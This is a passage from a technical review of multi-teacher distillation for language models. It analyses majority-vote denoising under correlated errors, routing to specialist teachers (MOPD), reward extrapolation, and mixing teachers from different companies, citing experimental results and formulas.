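Adding more teachers doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where a model's chance of error depends partly on something common to all the models and partly on its own luck. As the number of models grows, their individual luck averages out but the common part remains. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$ and the common part has weight $\rho$ (the correlation between models' underlying tendencies to err), the majority's error rate approaches

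$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For teachers that are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy of an unlimited number of teachers voting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.78 | 72% |
| 1 | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of teachers does slightly worse than three independent teachers. Chen estimated this kind of correlation at 0.78 for the 67 models on mathematics, which would limit the gain to about two points. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so a real vote might do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

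Long answers raise a further difficulty, because a language model at low temperature chooses the most probable next token, not the most common final answer. Suppose 60% of the teachers' texts reach the right answer, with 30% opening one way and 30% another, while the 40% that reach the wrong answer all open in a third way. The third opening is the most common, so the student begins with it and goes wrong. Drawing many complete answers from the student and taking the most common result avoids this, but uses more computing power.

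### Experiments with chess players and synthetic experts

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where moves are short and ratings measure skill well. They used about a billion human games from the website Lichess, and trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. The models had 50 million parameters and saw games only as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

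At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 can expect about 95% of the points against a player rated 1000. The advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, where a model imitates the mixture of players.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. They attribute this to how weak players lose, which is often by playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Different players blunder in different positions, so in any one position the blunder is usually less common than a sound move, and a model that always plays the most probable move avoids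 it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them because its training games were too uniform. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in each dataset, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same, because stronger players share more of their weaknesses. Three datasets that also differ in other ways cannot establish this firmly, but it fits the finding that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes.

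Abreu and colleagues obtained a larger gain by making the errors independent. They created up to 100 simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented people and places. For each fact, an expert had a fixed chance of knowing the truth, and otherwise believed a random falsehood of the right type, such as the wrong country. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of queries correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

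This works because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 split over many wrong ones. If there are 50 plausible wrong answers, each gets fewer than two votes on average. With only a few experts, the method mostly fails. If three experts each know 20% of the facts, at least two of them would be right on only about 10% of the facts. With five experts, that rises to about 26%.

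### Why a few frontier teachers gain less

A laboratory that distils from frontier models has perhaps three to five teachers, and their errors overlap. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what that overlap costs. When $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $r$, averaging them reduces random variation as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent models would. With Chen's figure of 0.46, 15 models are worth about two independent ones, and 100 would be worth only slightly more. The 100 simulated experts were worth 100.

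The teachers also differ in accuracy, and an equal vote lets weaker teachers outvote a stronger one. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. A student that learns from the majority answer therefore does worse than one that learns from the best teacher alone.

Votes among real models show both problems. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on easier ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a small gain for 17 models that answer questions about images. A vote weighted by the models' confidence scored 86.7%,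 compared with 86.3% for the best model. On 2.5% of those questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and the errors they shared contributed to those wrong majorities.

Combining different models improves results when the models are about equally good. Chen found that answers from three different models of similar accuracy scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other groups of similar capability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine, but they usually gained fewer than two correct answers per 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they gave 4.3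 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to settle on an answer.

These experiments measured the vote that a student would imitate, but did not train a student. Their results therefore indicate roughly what a student could gain from such teachers through denoising alone. A student might do better by learning which teacher to trust on which kind of question, but that additional gain would come from selection, not denoising.

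Averaging out errors is also unlikely to give a student an ability that none of its teachers had. If every teacher fails a task for the same reason, a vote among them will fail too. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess models made fewer mistakes, but that the experiments offer no evidence that the models could find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

Small gains in reliability can still add up over a long task. The chess models gained hundreds of rating points from an average improvement of about two percentage points per move. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, each of which must succeed. If the teachers manage each step 90% of the time, they complete the attack in about 35% of attempts. If averaging out errors raised a student's success rate per step to 95%, it would complete the attack in about 60% of attempts. Someone with access to the teachers could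 get much of the same improvement by asking several of them at every step and taking the most common answer.

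## Taking each skill from the teacher that is best at it

Frontier models share many of their mistakes, so a laboratory may gain more from their different strengths than from averaging their answers. To use those strengths by selecting among teachers, it only needs training text in which each kind of question is answered by a teacher that handles it well.

### When following the better teacher pays off

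Abreu and colleagues worked out a condition for two teachers, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be the average reward that teacher $a$ earns on input $x$, and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the share of the training text on $x$ that comes from $a$. A student that imitates the text perfectly can outscore both teachers only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

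One bracket compares the teachers' rewards, and the other compares how much text they supply. Their product is positive when the teacher that does better on an input also supplies more of the text about it. The product has to be positive on average over the test, but not for every input.

The proof compares the student's reward with each teacher's. On input $x$, the student answers like $a$ with probability $g(a\mid x)$ and like $b$ with probability $g(b\mid x)$, so its expected reward is $g(a\mid x)\,r_x(f_a)+g(b\mid x)\,r_x(f_b)$. Subtracting $a$'s reward leaves $g(b\mid x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$, which must be positive on average over inputs for the student to beat $a$. Similarly, $g(a\mid x)\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))$ must be positive on average for the student to beat $b$. Adding the two conditions gives the theorem.

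In the earlier example, teacher A led by 30 points in coding and teacher B by 30 points in biology. If the better teacher supplies three quarters of the text on each subject, the product is $30\times0.5=15$ for coding and $(-30)\times(-0.5)=15$ for biology. The condition holds, and the student beats both teachers on a test split equally between the subjects. The condition does not guarantee this, however. If 90% of the test is coding, the product still averages 15, but the student scores 71.5 and teacher A scores 76.

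By the same algebra, a perfect imitator's reward on any input lies between its two teachers' rewards, so at best it matches the better teacher. If the laboratory takes all its coding text from A and all its biology text from B, the student exactly matches the teacher envelope, which is the better teacher's score on each benchmark. It could exceed the envelope only by following different teachers on different questions within the same benchmark, and it would still fail any question that both teachers always get wrong.

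Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts like those in their denoising experiment. They divided the facts about their invented world into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert either 1% or 10% of the facts. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how closely experts kept to their own subjects. An expert with accuracy $s$ on a cluster wrote down each fact from that cluster with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$, an expert with zero accuracy on a cluster wrote down none of its facts, and at $\alpha=0.8$ it wrote down one in five, all of them wrong.

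When each expert knows little, lowering $\alpha$ slightly below 1 makes much more of its writing false. If an expert knows 1% of the facts perfectly and is wrong about the rest, everything it writes is true at $\alpha=1$, but only about half is true at 0.99 and less than 5% at 0.8. GPT-2, trained on a million paragraphs, answered almost every query correctly when there were enough experts, and its accuracy rose steadily with $\alpha$. The experts' false beliefs seem to have been random, as in the denoising experiment, so averaging probably explains part of this success.

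### One specialist for each domain

A company that trains its own teachers can decide which of them the student follows. Ma and colleagues, at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, do this with a method they call multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The method has spread quickly, and *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers use it.

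The method addresses a problem with using reinforcement learning to make one model good at mathematics, software engineering and following instructions. Training on all of these together can improve one skill at the expense of another, and training on them in turn can erode what the model learned earlier. When Ma and colleagues trained the skills in turn, the model's mathematics scores fell during the later software stage.

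MOPD starts from one general model fine-tuned on examples from every domain. The developer copies this model once for each domain and trains each copy with reinforcement learning suited to that domain. For example, the mathematics copy is rewarded for correct final answers, while the software copy practises in an environment where it can run code. Different teams can train these specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one domain does not affect the others.

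The specialists then become the teachers, with their weights frozen. The student begins as another copy of the general model. At each training step it answers a batch of prompts from all the domains, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the answer token by token, as in any on-policy distillation. Each prompt must have a domain label during training, but the finished student works without labels or teachers.

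In the notation used earlier, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim s}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i\sum_v s_i(v)\,\log\frac{s_i(v)}{t^{(d)}_i(v)}\Big]$$

$s$ and $t$ are still the student's and the teacher's token probabilities, but the answers $y$ now come from the student, and the superscript $d$ marks the specialist for the prompt's domain. Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, called "reverse" because the student's probabilities come before the teacher's. It is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the specialist, but it adds little when the student gives low probability to some of the specialist's alternatives.

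Ma and colleagues usually evaluate only the token that the student wrote. The reward for that token is $\log t^{(d)}_i(y_i)-\log s_i(y_i)$. If the student gave the token a probability of 10% and the specialist gives it 40%, the reward is about 1.4 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 1%, the reward is about −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. They cap the rewards at 5 in either direction so that no single token can destabilise training. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer. Rewarding every token lets the student learn from far fewer examples. The student reached roughly the specialists' level after about 25,000 examples of instruction following and 30,000 of software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close.

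### How much the student inherits

To compare domains where models have more or less room to improve, Ma and colleagues use a normalised score. For a domain $d$ it is

$$\tilde s_d=\frac{s_d-s_d^{\text{start}}}{s_d^{\text{teacher}}-s_d^{\text{start}}}$$

where $s_d$ is the student's accuracy, $s_d^{\text{start}}$ is that of the general model it started from, and $s_d^{\text{teacher}}$ is that of the specialist. A value of 0 means that the student learned nothing, and 1 means that it matches the specialist. In software engineering, for example, the general model solved 35.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the specialist 51.2% and the student 50.4%, which gives a score of 0.95.

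A student based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter open model, averaged 0.937 over three domains. Joint reinforcement learning averaged 0.882, fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers 0.824, and training on the domains in turn 0.775. The student scored lower than the specialist on four of the five benchmarks. It scored higher only on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, by 1.7 points.

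Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. This student scored higher than the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and lower on the other two, by 0.8 and 2.2 points. The biggest lead was on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Each problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points, so this lead is about half a problem.

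The student mostly inherited these skills from the specialists, which had acquired them through reinforcement learning. It combined nearly all of them in one model, which is valuable to a developer and can put the student's overall performance well above any single teacher's. But anyone who had tested every specialist would have predicted the student's scores to within a few points.

A second round of training supports this reading. Ma and colleagues started from the finished student, used further reinforcement learning to train new mathematics and instruction specialists, and then distilled those into a new student. The specialists improved, reaching a normalised score of 1.030, and the new student again finished slightly behind its teachers, at 0.986.

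Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, found the same pattern in a controlled comparison. They trained students with MOPD and three other forms of distillation, tuning each method separately. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, and with an 8-billion-parameter model they recovered roughly 97% of the teachers' gains. Results for a single method varied by about two percentage points between training runs with different random seeds, so many published differences between methods may be due to chance. Joint reinforcement learning, which Ma and colleagues had found inferior, recovered 100% of the teachers' gains or slightly more.

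One of the four methods was plain fine-tuning on the teachers' correct written answers, and MOPD needed 15 to 23 times as much computing time to match its results. A laboratory that can get only text from its teachers may therefore lose little, at least when the teachers and the student all began as the same model, as they did in this comparison.

Close imitation may hold a student back once it has caught up. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, tracked a 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy during training and how far its token probabilities were from the teachers'. In mathematics, the student's estimated accuracy matched or exceeded the teacher's at 170 of 200 steps, but its probabilities still differed, so ordinary MOPD would have kept pushing it towards the teacher. The researchers reduced the teacher's influence as the student caught up, and raised it again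 if the student's performance slipped. Together with a better starting model, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 31.4 to 32.2. The gain is small, and programming scores fell slightly from where training had started.

### Students that outscore their best teacher

Some students clearly outperform their teachers. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on three public specialists of the same size, one each for mathematics, code and logic. All four models share an ancestor. The student learned from the teachers' hidden states as well as their token probabilities. Hidden states are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, so they may contain information that the final probabilities don't. Training began by matching hidden states in the student's last three layers and shifted gradually to token probabilities alone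 over the first ten updates with each teacher.

The study directly compared averaging the teachers with selecting one for each prompt. When every token's target was an equal mixture of all three teachers' probabilities, the student recovered 79% of the gains that the best teacher on each benchmark had made. Routing each prompt to its specialist teacher raised this to 90%. The difference was largest on a set of logic puzzles, where the student scored 40.7 with averaging and 51.8 with routing, apparently because the two teachers that are weak at logic diluted the predictions of the one that is good at it.

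Adding hidden states brought the figure to 105%, which is above the teacher envelope. The scores were:

| Benchmark | Best teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (logic puzzles) | 52.8 | 52.4 | −0.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 61.8 | 66.3 | +4.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 50.9 | 52.4 | +1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 74.3 | 73.1 | −1.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.0 | 65.7 | +3.7 |
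| MBPP+ (same programs, stricter tests) | 52.6 | 55.7 | +3.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.5 | 50.8 | −5.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.7 | 36.9 | −0.8 |
| Minerva (quantitative problems) | 33.8 | 36.3 | +2.5 |

On average, the student beats the envelope by 0.8 points and the best single teacher by 2.8. Chance could explain most of the individual leads. MuSR has 750 questions with one answer each, so the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points if we treat their results as independent. The two MBPP results come from the same programs, so they are not separate evidence. The lead on BIG-Bench Hard is harder to dismiss because it is about twice its standard error and a student that learned only from token probabilities also beat the best teacher there, scoring 65.4.

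An added reward signal cannot explain the result, because nobody graded the student's answers during training, but answer length might. The researchers cut off all models after 8,192 tokens on BIG-Bench Hard, and they note that models of this kind often reach that limit before finishing programming problems. A student that reasons more briefly than its teachers would score higher on BIG-Bench Hard without knowing more. The programming gains also do not depend on this training method, since averaging the three teachers' weights beat the best teacher on both MBPP tests.

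In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) designed their teachers to complement one another. They trained the first teacher on the full set of problems and had it attempt each one 16 times. They then removed the problems it solved more than half the time and trained a second teacher, from the same starting model, on the rest. They repeated this process, each time removing the problems the newest teacher had mastered, until they had four teachers.

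During distillation, the student learned each problem only from teachers that had solved it reliably, weighted in proportion to $\exp(s/0.25)$, where $s$ is the teacher's success rate on that problem. For example, two teachers with success rates of 90% and 60% would get weights of 77% and 23%. If one teacher was clearly the best on a problem, an extra loss term encouraged the student to copy the token choices that set that teacher apart from the others, which counteracts the dilution that averaging causes.

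With Qwen3-1.7B, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the student averaged 16.70% on seven mathematics competitions. The best teacher averaged 16.37% and the envelope was 17.74%, so the student beat the best teacher and closed about 24% of the gap between that teacher and the envelope. But if the competitions had their usual 30 to 40 problems, with eight attempts at each, the student's lead is only five more correct answers in almost 1,800 attempts, which luck in sampling the answers could easily produce. Without the extra term in the loss, the student scored 15.99%, below the best teacher.

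The same paper reports the score the four teachers would get if the best of them answered each problem. With three groups of competitions weighted equally, that score is 31.3%, compared with about 24.3% for the best single teacher and 24.6% for the student. The student therefore achieved only about 4% of the improvement over the best single teacher that would come from choosing the best teacher for each problem. The 31.3% is somewhat too high because a teacher can come out best on a problem through luck in its eight attempts, but the student probably still did not learn most of the teachers' complementary abilities. The paper does not say whether the student solved any problem that all four teachers missed.

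Other results from this study are stronger. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 21.97% on the mathematics competitions, compared with 20.55% for its best teacher, and led in all three groups. The 1.7-billion-parameter student also beat the best of four teachers by 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 1.8 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Each of these two subjects had only one benchmark, so beating the best teacher also meant beating the envelope. On the programming problems, however, the student had become more reliable without solving a wider range of them. It solved 32.9% at least once in eight attempts, while one of the teachers solved 34.3%.

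The researchers used graded answers mainly to set each teacher's weight, and they did not reward the student for its own correct answers.

### Going further in the teacher's direction

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, passed the envelope by a route that does not depend on combining teachers. Their method, reward extrapolation, trains the student to exaggerate whatever reinforcement learning changed in its teacher. Let $b(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gave an answer before reinforcement learning, and $t(y\mid x)$ the probability afterwards. The student $s$ maximises

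$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim s}\left[\lambda\log\frac{t(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,b)\big]$$

The logarithm acts as a reward for answers that the teacher's training made more likely. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the student close to the original model. With $\lambda=1$, the formula reduces to ordinary on-policy distillation, and the ideal student equals the teacher. With a larger $\lambda$, the ideal student's probabilities are proportional to

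$$t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{t(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

so it moves past the teacher in the same direction. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of one of them from 20% to 40%. At $\lambda=1.25$, the setting that worked best, the student aims for 46%.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both teachers into the original model. Ordinary on-policy distillation produced a student that scored 0.4 points above the mathematics teacher and 0.6 points below the programming teacher. With extrapolation, the student beat both teachers on all seven benchmarks. It averaged 47.7% in mathematics, against the mathematics teacher's 46.0%, and 62.0% in programming, against the programming teacher's 61.2%.

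The student's lead in mathematics is probably not noise, since the researchers drew 32 answers to every problem and the student led on each of four competitions. Choosing the best teacher for each skill doesn't explain the lead either, because extrapolation put the student 2.0 points ahead with only the mathematics teacher. With only the programming teacher, the student gained 0.9 points. Combining the two teachers added nothing to what extrapolation achieves with one.

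The extra ability comes from the reward built into the formula, which in effect continues the teacher's reinforcement learning. To check whether the teacher had stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its mathematics average rose by 0.9 points, less than half the gain from 50 steps of extrapolation. Students trained with extrapolation also write longer answers, and the additional reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 made training unstable and sometimes lowered scores, because the student began to favor tokens with extreme probability ratios.

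The student no longer outperformed its teacher when the teacher was much larger. When Yang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics average from 42.6% to 45.3%, still below the teacher's 59.7%. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which closed models do not provide.

### Letting an answer key choose the teacher

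Routing questions by subject does not always select the best teacher. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three 8-billion-parameter teachers, specialized in chemistry, materials science and physics. On the training questions, the teacher for the subject was right 52.9% of the time, while at least one of the three was right 65.7% of the time. The chemistry teacher was better at physics questions than the physics teacher.

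Luck may explain much of that difference, because the questions were multiple choice and each teacher answered only once. When the matching specialist was wrong, one of the other two teachers was right 27% of the time. If each question had four options, at least one of two teachers guessing independently would be right 44% of the time. A correct answer from another subject's teacher is therefore weak evidence that it knew something the specialist did not.

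For each question, the method uses only the teachers whose answers match the answer key. When the student gets the question wrong, each of these teachers writes a comment on the student's attempt, and a filter removes comments that reveal the answer. A slowly updated copy of the student reads the remaining comments, along with a correct attempt by the student if there is one. The student then trains to match the probabilities that this copy assigns to the tokens of the student's answer. The teachers contribute only text, so in principle closed models could be teachers.

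With Qwen3-8B, the student averaged 67.1% over the three subjects, compared with 63.3% when each specialist answered questions in its own subject. The 63.3% is close to the envelope, though it could be slightly below it if a teacher from another subject did better on one of the tests. Nearly all of the student's 3.8-point lead came from chemistry, where it beat the specialist by 15 points; in physics it was 4.9 points behind. Each subject had only 79 test questions, so one question changes a subject's score by 1.3 points. The chemistry gain, about 12 questions, is probably real, but the overall lead is less certain.

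The result also depends on the model the student starts from. Students based on the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 scored 3.9 and 3.3 points below their specialists, and one based on Llama 3.1 scored 8.2 points below. A student based on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 scored 7.8 points above its specialists, but they were easy to beat in physics because specialised training had lowered the physics score from 62.8% to 53.2%. The student's 64.6% in physics was only 1.8 points above the original model's score.

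The answer key helped. When He and colleagues let all three teachers comment even when they had answered incorrectly, the Qwen3-8B student's average fell to 60.6%, lower than before this stage of training. A student that learned only from its own correct attempts reached 58.9%, so the teachers' comments also helped beyond grading alone.

Most of that benefit came from the specialist in the question's subject. The student averaged 65.1% when it learned only from that specialist, and only on questions the specialist had answered correctly. Adding teachers from other subjects raised the average by another two points, or about five of the 237 test questions. On the 34% of training questions that no teacher had answered correctly, the student could learn only from its own occasional correct answers.

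## Teachers from different companies, known only through their text

Most of the successful students so far learned from teachers that had started as copies of the student or shared an ancestor model with it, and most of the methods used the teachers' token probabilities. A laboratory that wants to combine rival companies' closed models has neither advantage.

### Why a shared origin helps

Ma and colleagues tested whether a shared origin matters by changing one of the student's teachers. They kept the specialists in instruction following and software engineering and replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that is better at mathematics but was not derived from the student. The student averaged 50.0% on the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions before distillation. Its average rose to 58.4% with the original specialist and fell to 48.6% with Qwen3-235B-A22B.

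The new teacher assigned low probability to the student's text. In on-policy distillation, the average reward per token is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher. That divergence began at about 0.04 with the original specialist and 0.19 with the new teacher. The new teacher's feedback therefore mostly penalised what the student wrote, and the student's answers became less varied. In a second version, the student learned from the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, which gave it some information about what the teacher would write. Training broke down after about 18 steps, and the student ended below 1% on both competitions. The damage was mostly confined to mathematics. The student still solved 51.2% of the software engineering tasks, slightly more than with the original teachers.

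The swap changed both the teacher's size and its origin, so either could have caused the failure. But the new teacher was still a Qwen3 model, like the student's base model. A model from another company would probably differ more from the student.

Fang and colleagues also tried less closely related teachers. They gave their 1.5-billion-parameter student three 7-billion-parameter teachers that other groups had developed separately. These are the average scores on the six benchmarks that both experiments share:

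| | Related 1.5B teachers | Separately developed 7B teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Best teacher on each benchmark | 53.9 | 65.5 |
| Student before distillation | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Student trained on token probabilities | 52.6 | 40.7 |
| Student trained on hidden states as well | 54.6 | 43.5 |

The second set of teachers was much stronger, but the student gained only 4.8 points from their token probabilities, compared with 16.7 from the teachers related to it. Size may again be a cause. Both runs also lasted only 62 training steps, so the student might have caught up with more training. All these models shared a vocabulary and the underlying Qwen architecture, whereas models from rival companies would not.

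Both experiments used methods that can't be used with closed models. Training on a teacher's written answers doesn't involve scoring the student's text, and it can work when the teacher comes from another company. For example, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on instruction-following examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before any on-policy distillation. It is less clear whether text from several outside teachers is better than text from one.

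### Different vocabularies and hidden reasoning

A distillation loss can directly compare two models' token probabilities only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unhelpful" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "helpful", the models have different lists of tokens and their token positions don't line up after that word. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing teachers that shared the student's vocabulary. Training on the teachers' written text also avoids it, because the student can divide that text into its own tokens.

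FuseLLM (Wan and colleagues, 2024), an early method for combining separate models, merges several models' output probabilities into one training target, so it has to match tokens between vocabularies when these differ. FuseChat-3.0 followed in 2025. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared both with their own method, using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. The original model averaged 66.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 67.8 after training with FuseLLM and 73.0 after training with FuseChat-3.0.

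About 70% of FuseChat's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge rates the answers. On the other seven benchmarks it gained 2.1 points on average, and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 75.4 to 71.8. Shi and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate module for each subject on the model's own answers after filtering out bad ones, averaged 75.4 without any outside teacher. Better training can therefore produce gains as large as those from outside teachers. The comparison also has no student that learned from only one teacher, so it doesn't measure what the others added.

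A shared vocabulary would not reveal the reasoning that closed models hide, but a laboratory can ask a teacher to explain an answer. Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Answers*, built a method called TinyLLM around such explanations. They showed each teacher a multiple-choice question together with the correct option and asked it to explain why that option was right. The student then learned to choose the answer and to write each teacher's explanation:

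$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\sum_m \alpha_m\,\mathcal{L}_m$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on the correct answers, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the loss on teacher $m$'s explanations, and $\alpha_m$ is that teacher's weight. Each teacher had its own prompt prefix, which marked the one to imitate, so the student did not have to blend them.

The teachers were Google's 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 xlarge and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat. The largest student, a 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model, averaged 73.9% on six benchmarks of commonsense and biomedical questions, 9.4 points above the better teacher. But a student trained only on the correct answers scored 70.3%, which also beat both teachers, so the teachers' explanations account for 3.6 points of the lead.

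Explaining a known answer is also easier than finding it. The explanation leaves out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model needs on a hard problem, which may be what a student most needs to learn.

### When teachers contradict each other

Giving the teachers the correct answer keeps their reasoning from supporting different ones. Without this step, Tian and colleagues' student averaged 71.7%, 2.2 points lower than with it.

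*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) extended TinyLLM to more teachers and did not show them the answers. It started with FLAN-T5 xlarge, then added Llama 2-chat, the biomedical model BioMistral-7B and finally Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest student had 783 million parameters. In one version it learned from every teacher's explanation of each question, and in another from only one, which a separate small model called a router selected. The average scores on four benchmarks were:

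| Number of teachers | All explanations | One selected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 67.2 |

When the student learned from all the explanations, adding a second teacher helped, but adding a third cancelled the gain. The researchers reduced each teacher's weight as they added more, so the total weight of the explanations in training did not increase. BioMistral answered only 23% of the riddles in one benchmark correctly, so many of its explanations there presumably supported wrong answers. But adding the strongest of the four teachers last did not help either. Two smaller students also did best with two teachers.

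These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The paper reports two PubMedQA scores, 50.5% and 54.25%, for what appears to be the same small student with four teachers, though the scores it reports on the other three benchmarks are the same both times. But an extension to six teachers and a fifth benchmark shows a similar pattern. Learning from all six teachers' explanations gave an average of 58.8%, compared with 60.7% for learning from one teacher and 65.2% for selecting one explanation per question.

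Merging the explanations worked much worse than selecting one. When GPT-4 combined the four teachers' explanations into one text, the student scored 63.3%, about the same as a student trained only on the answer key. This matches Fang and colleagues' earlier finding that choosing the right teacher for each prompt beats averaging them all.

With the best selection method, the student averaged 67.6%, below the best teacher's 68.3%. It beat every teacher on two of the four benchmarks, but training on the answer key alone was enough to do that. On the other two, it finished more than 10 points behind the best teacher.

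The router needed about 2,000 questions with known answers to learn which teacher to choose. A laboratory can obtain these for school science or programming exercises, but it may not have them for the hardest tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

### A student that must decide whom to trust

Teachers also differ in how they reason and write. In *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that students of different teachers inherited different strengths and weaknesses. The four teachers were Qwen2.5-72B, QwQ-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model. The researchers prompted these teachers to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems and used about 200 problems for training.

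One way to combine the results is to train a separate student on each teacher's text and average the students' weights. But training on one teacher's text may raise a weight that training on another's lowers by the same amount. Averaging then leaves that weight unchanged, and the averaged model loses what both students learned by changing it. Cui and colleagues found that the averaged model was less robust in its logic and less factual, which they attribute to such conflicts.

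Their own method, COMPACT, trains one student and decides how much each teacher should count on each problem. Teacher $k$'s weight is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\exp(S_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\tau)},\qquad S_k=\beta_1 G_k+\beta_2 C_k-\beta_3 D_k$$

$G_k$ measures how much the teacher's reasoning raises the student's confidence in the correct answer, mainly at words such as "therefore". $C_k$ measures how well that reasoning agrees with the other teachers' reasoning, and $D_k$ measures how improbable the text is under the student model. The $\beta$ values set the importance of each score, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring teacher.

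The average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, commonsense and science were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 73.7 | 64.0 |
| Standard distillation from one teacher | 73.8 | 65.5 |
| Average of single-teacher students | 76.1 | 64.7 |
| COMPACT | 79.2 | 67.5 |

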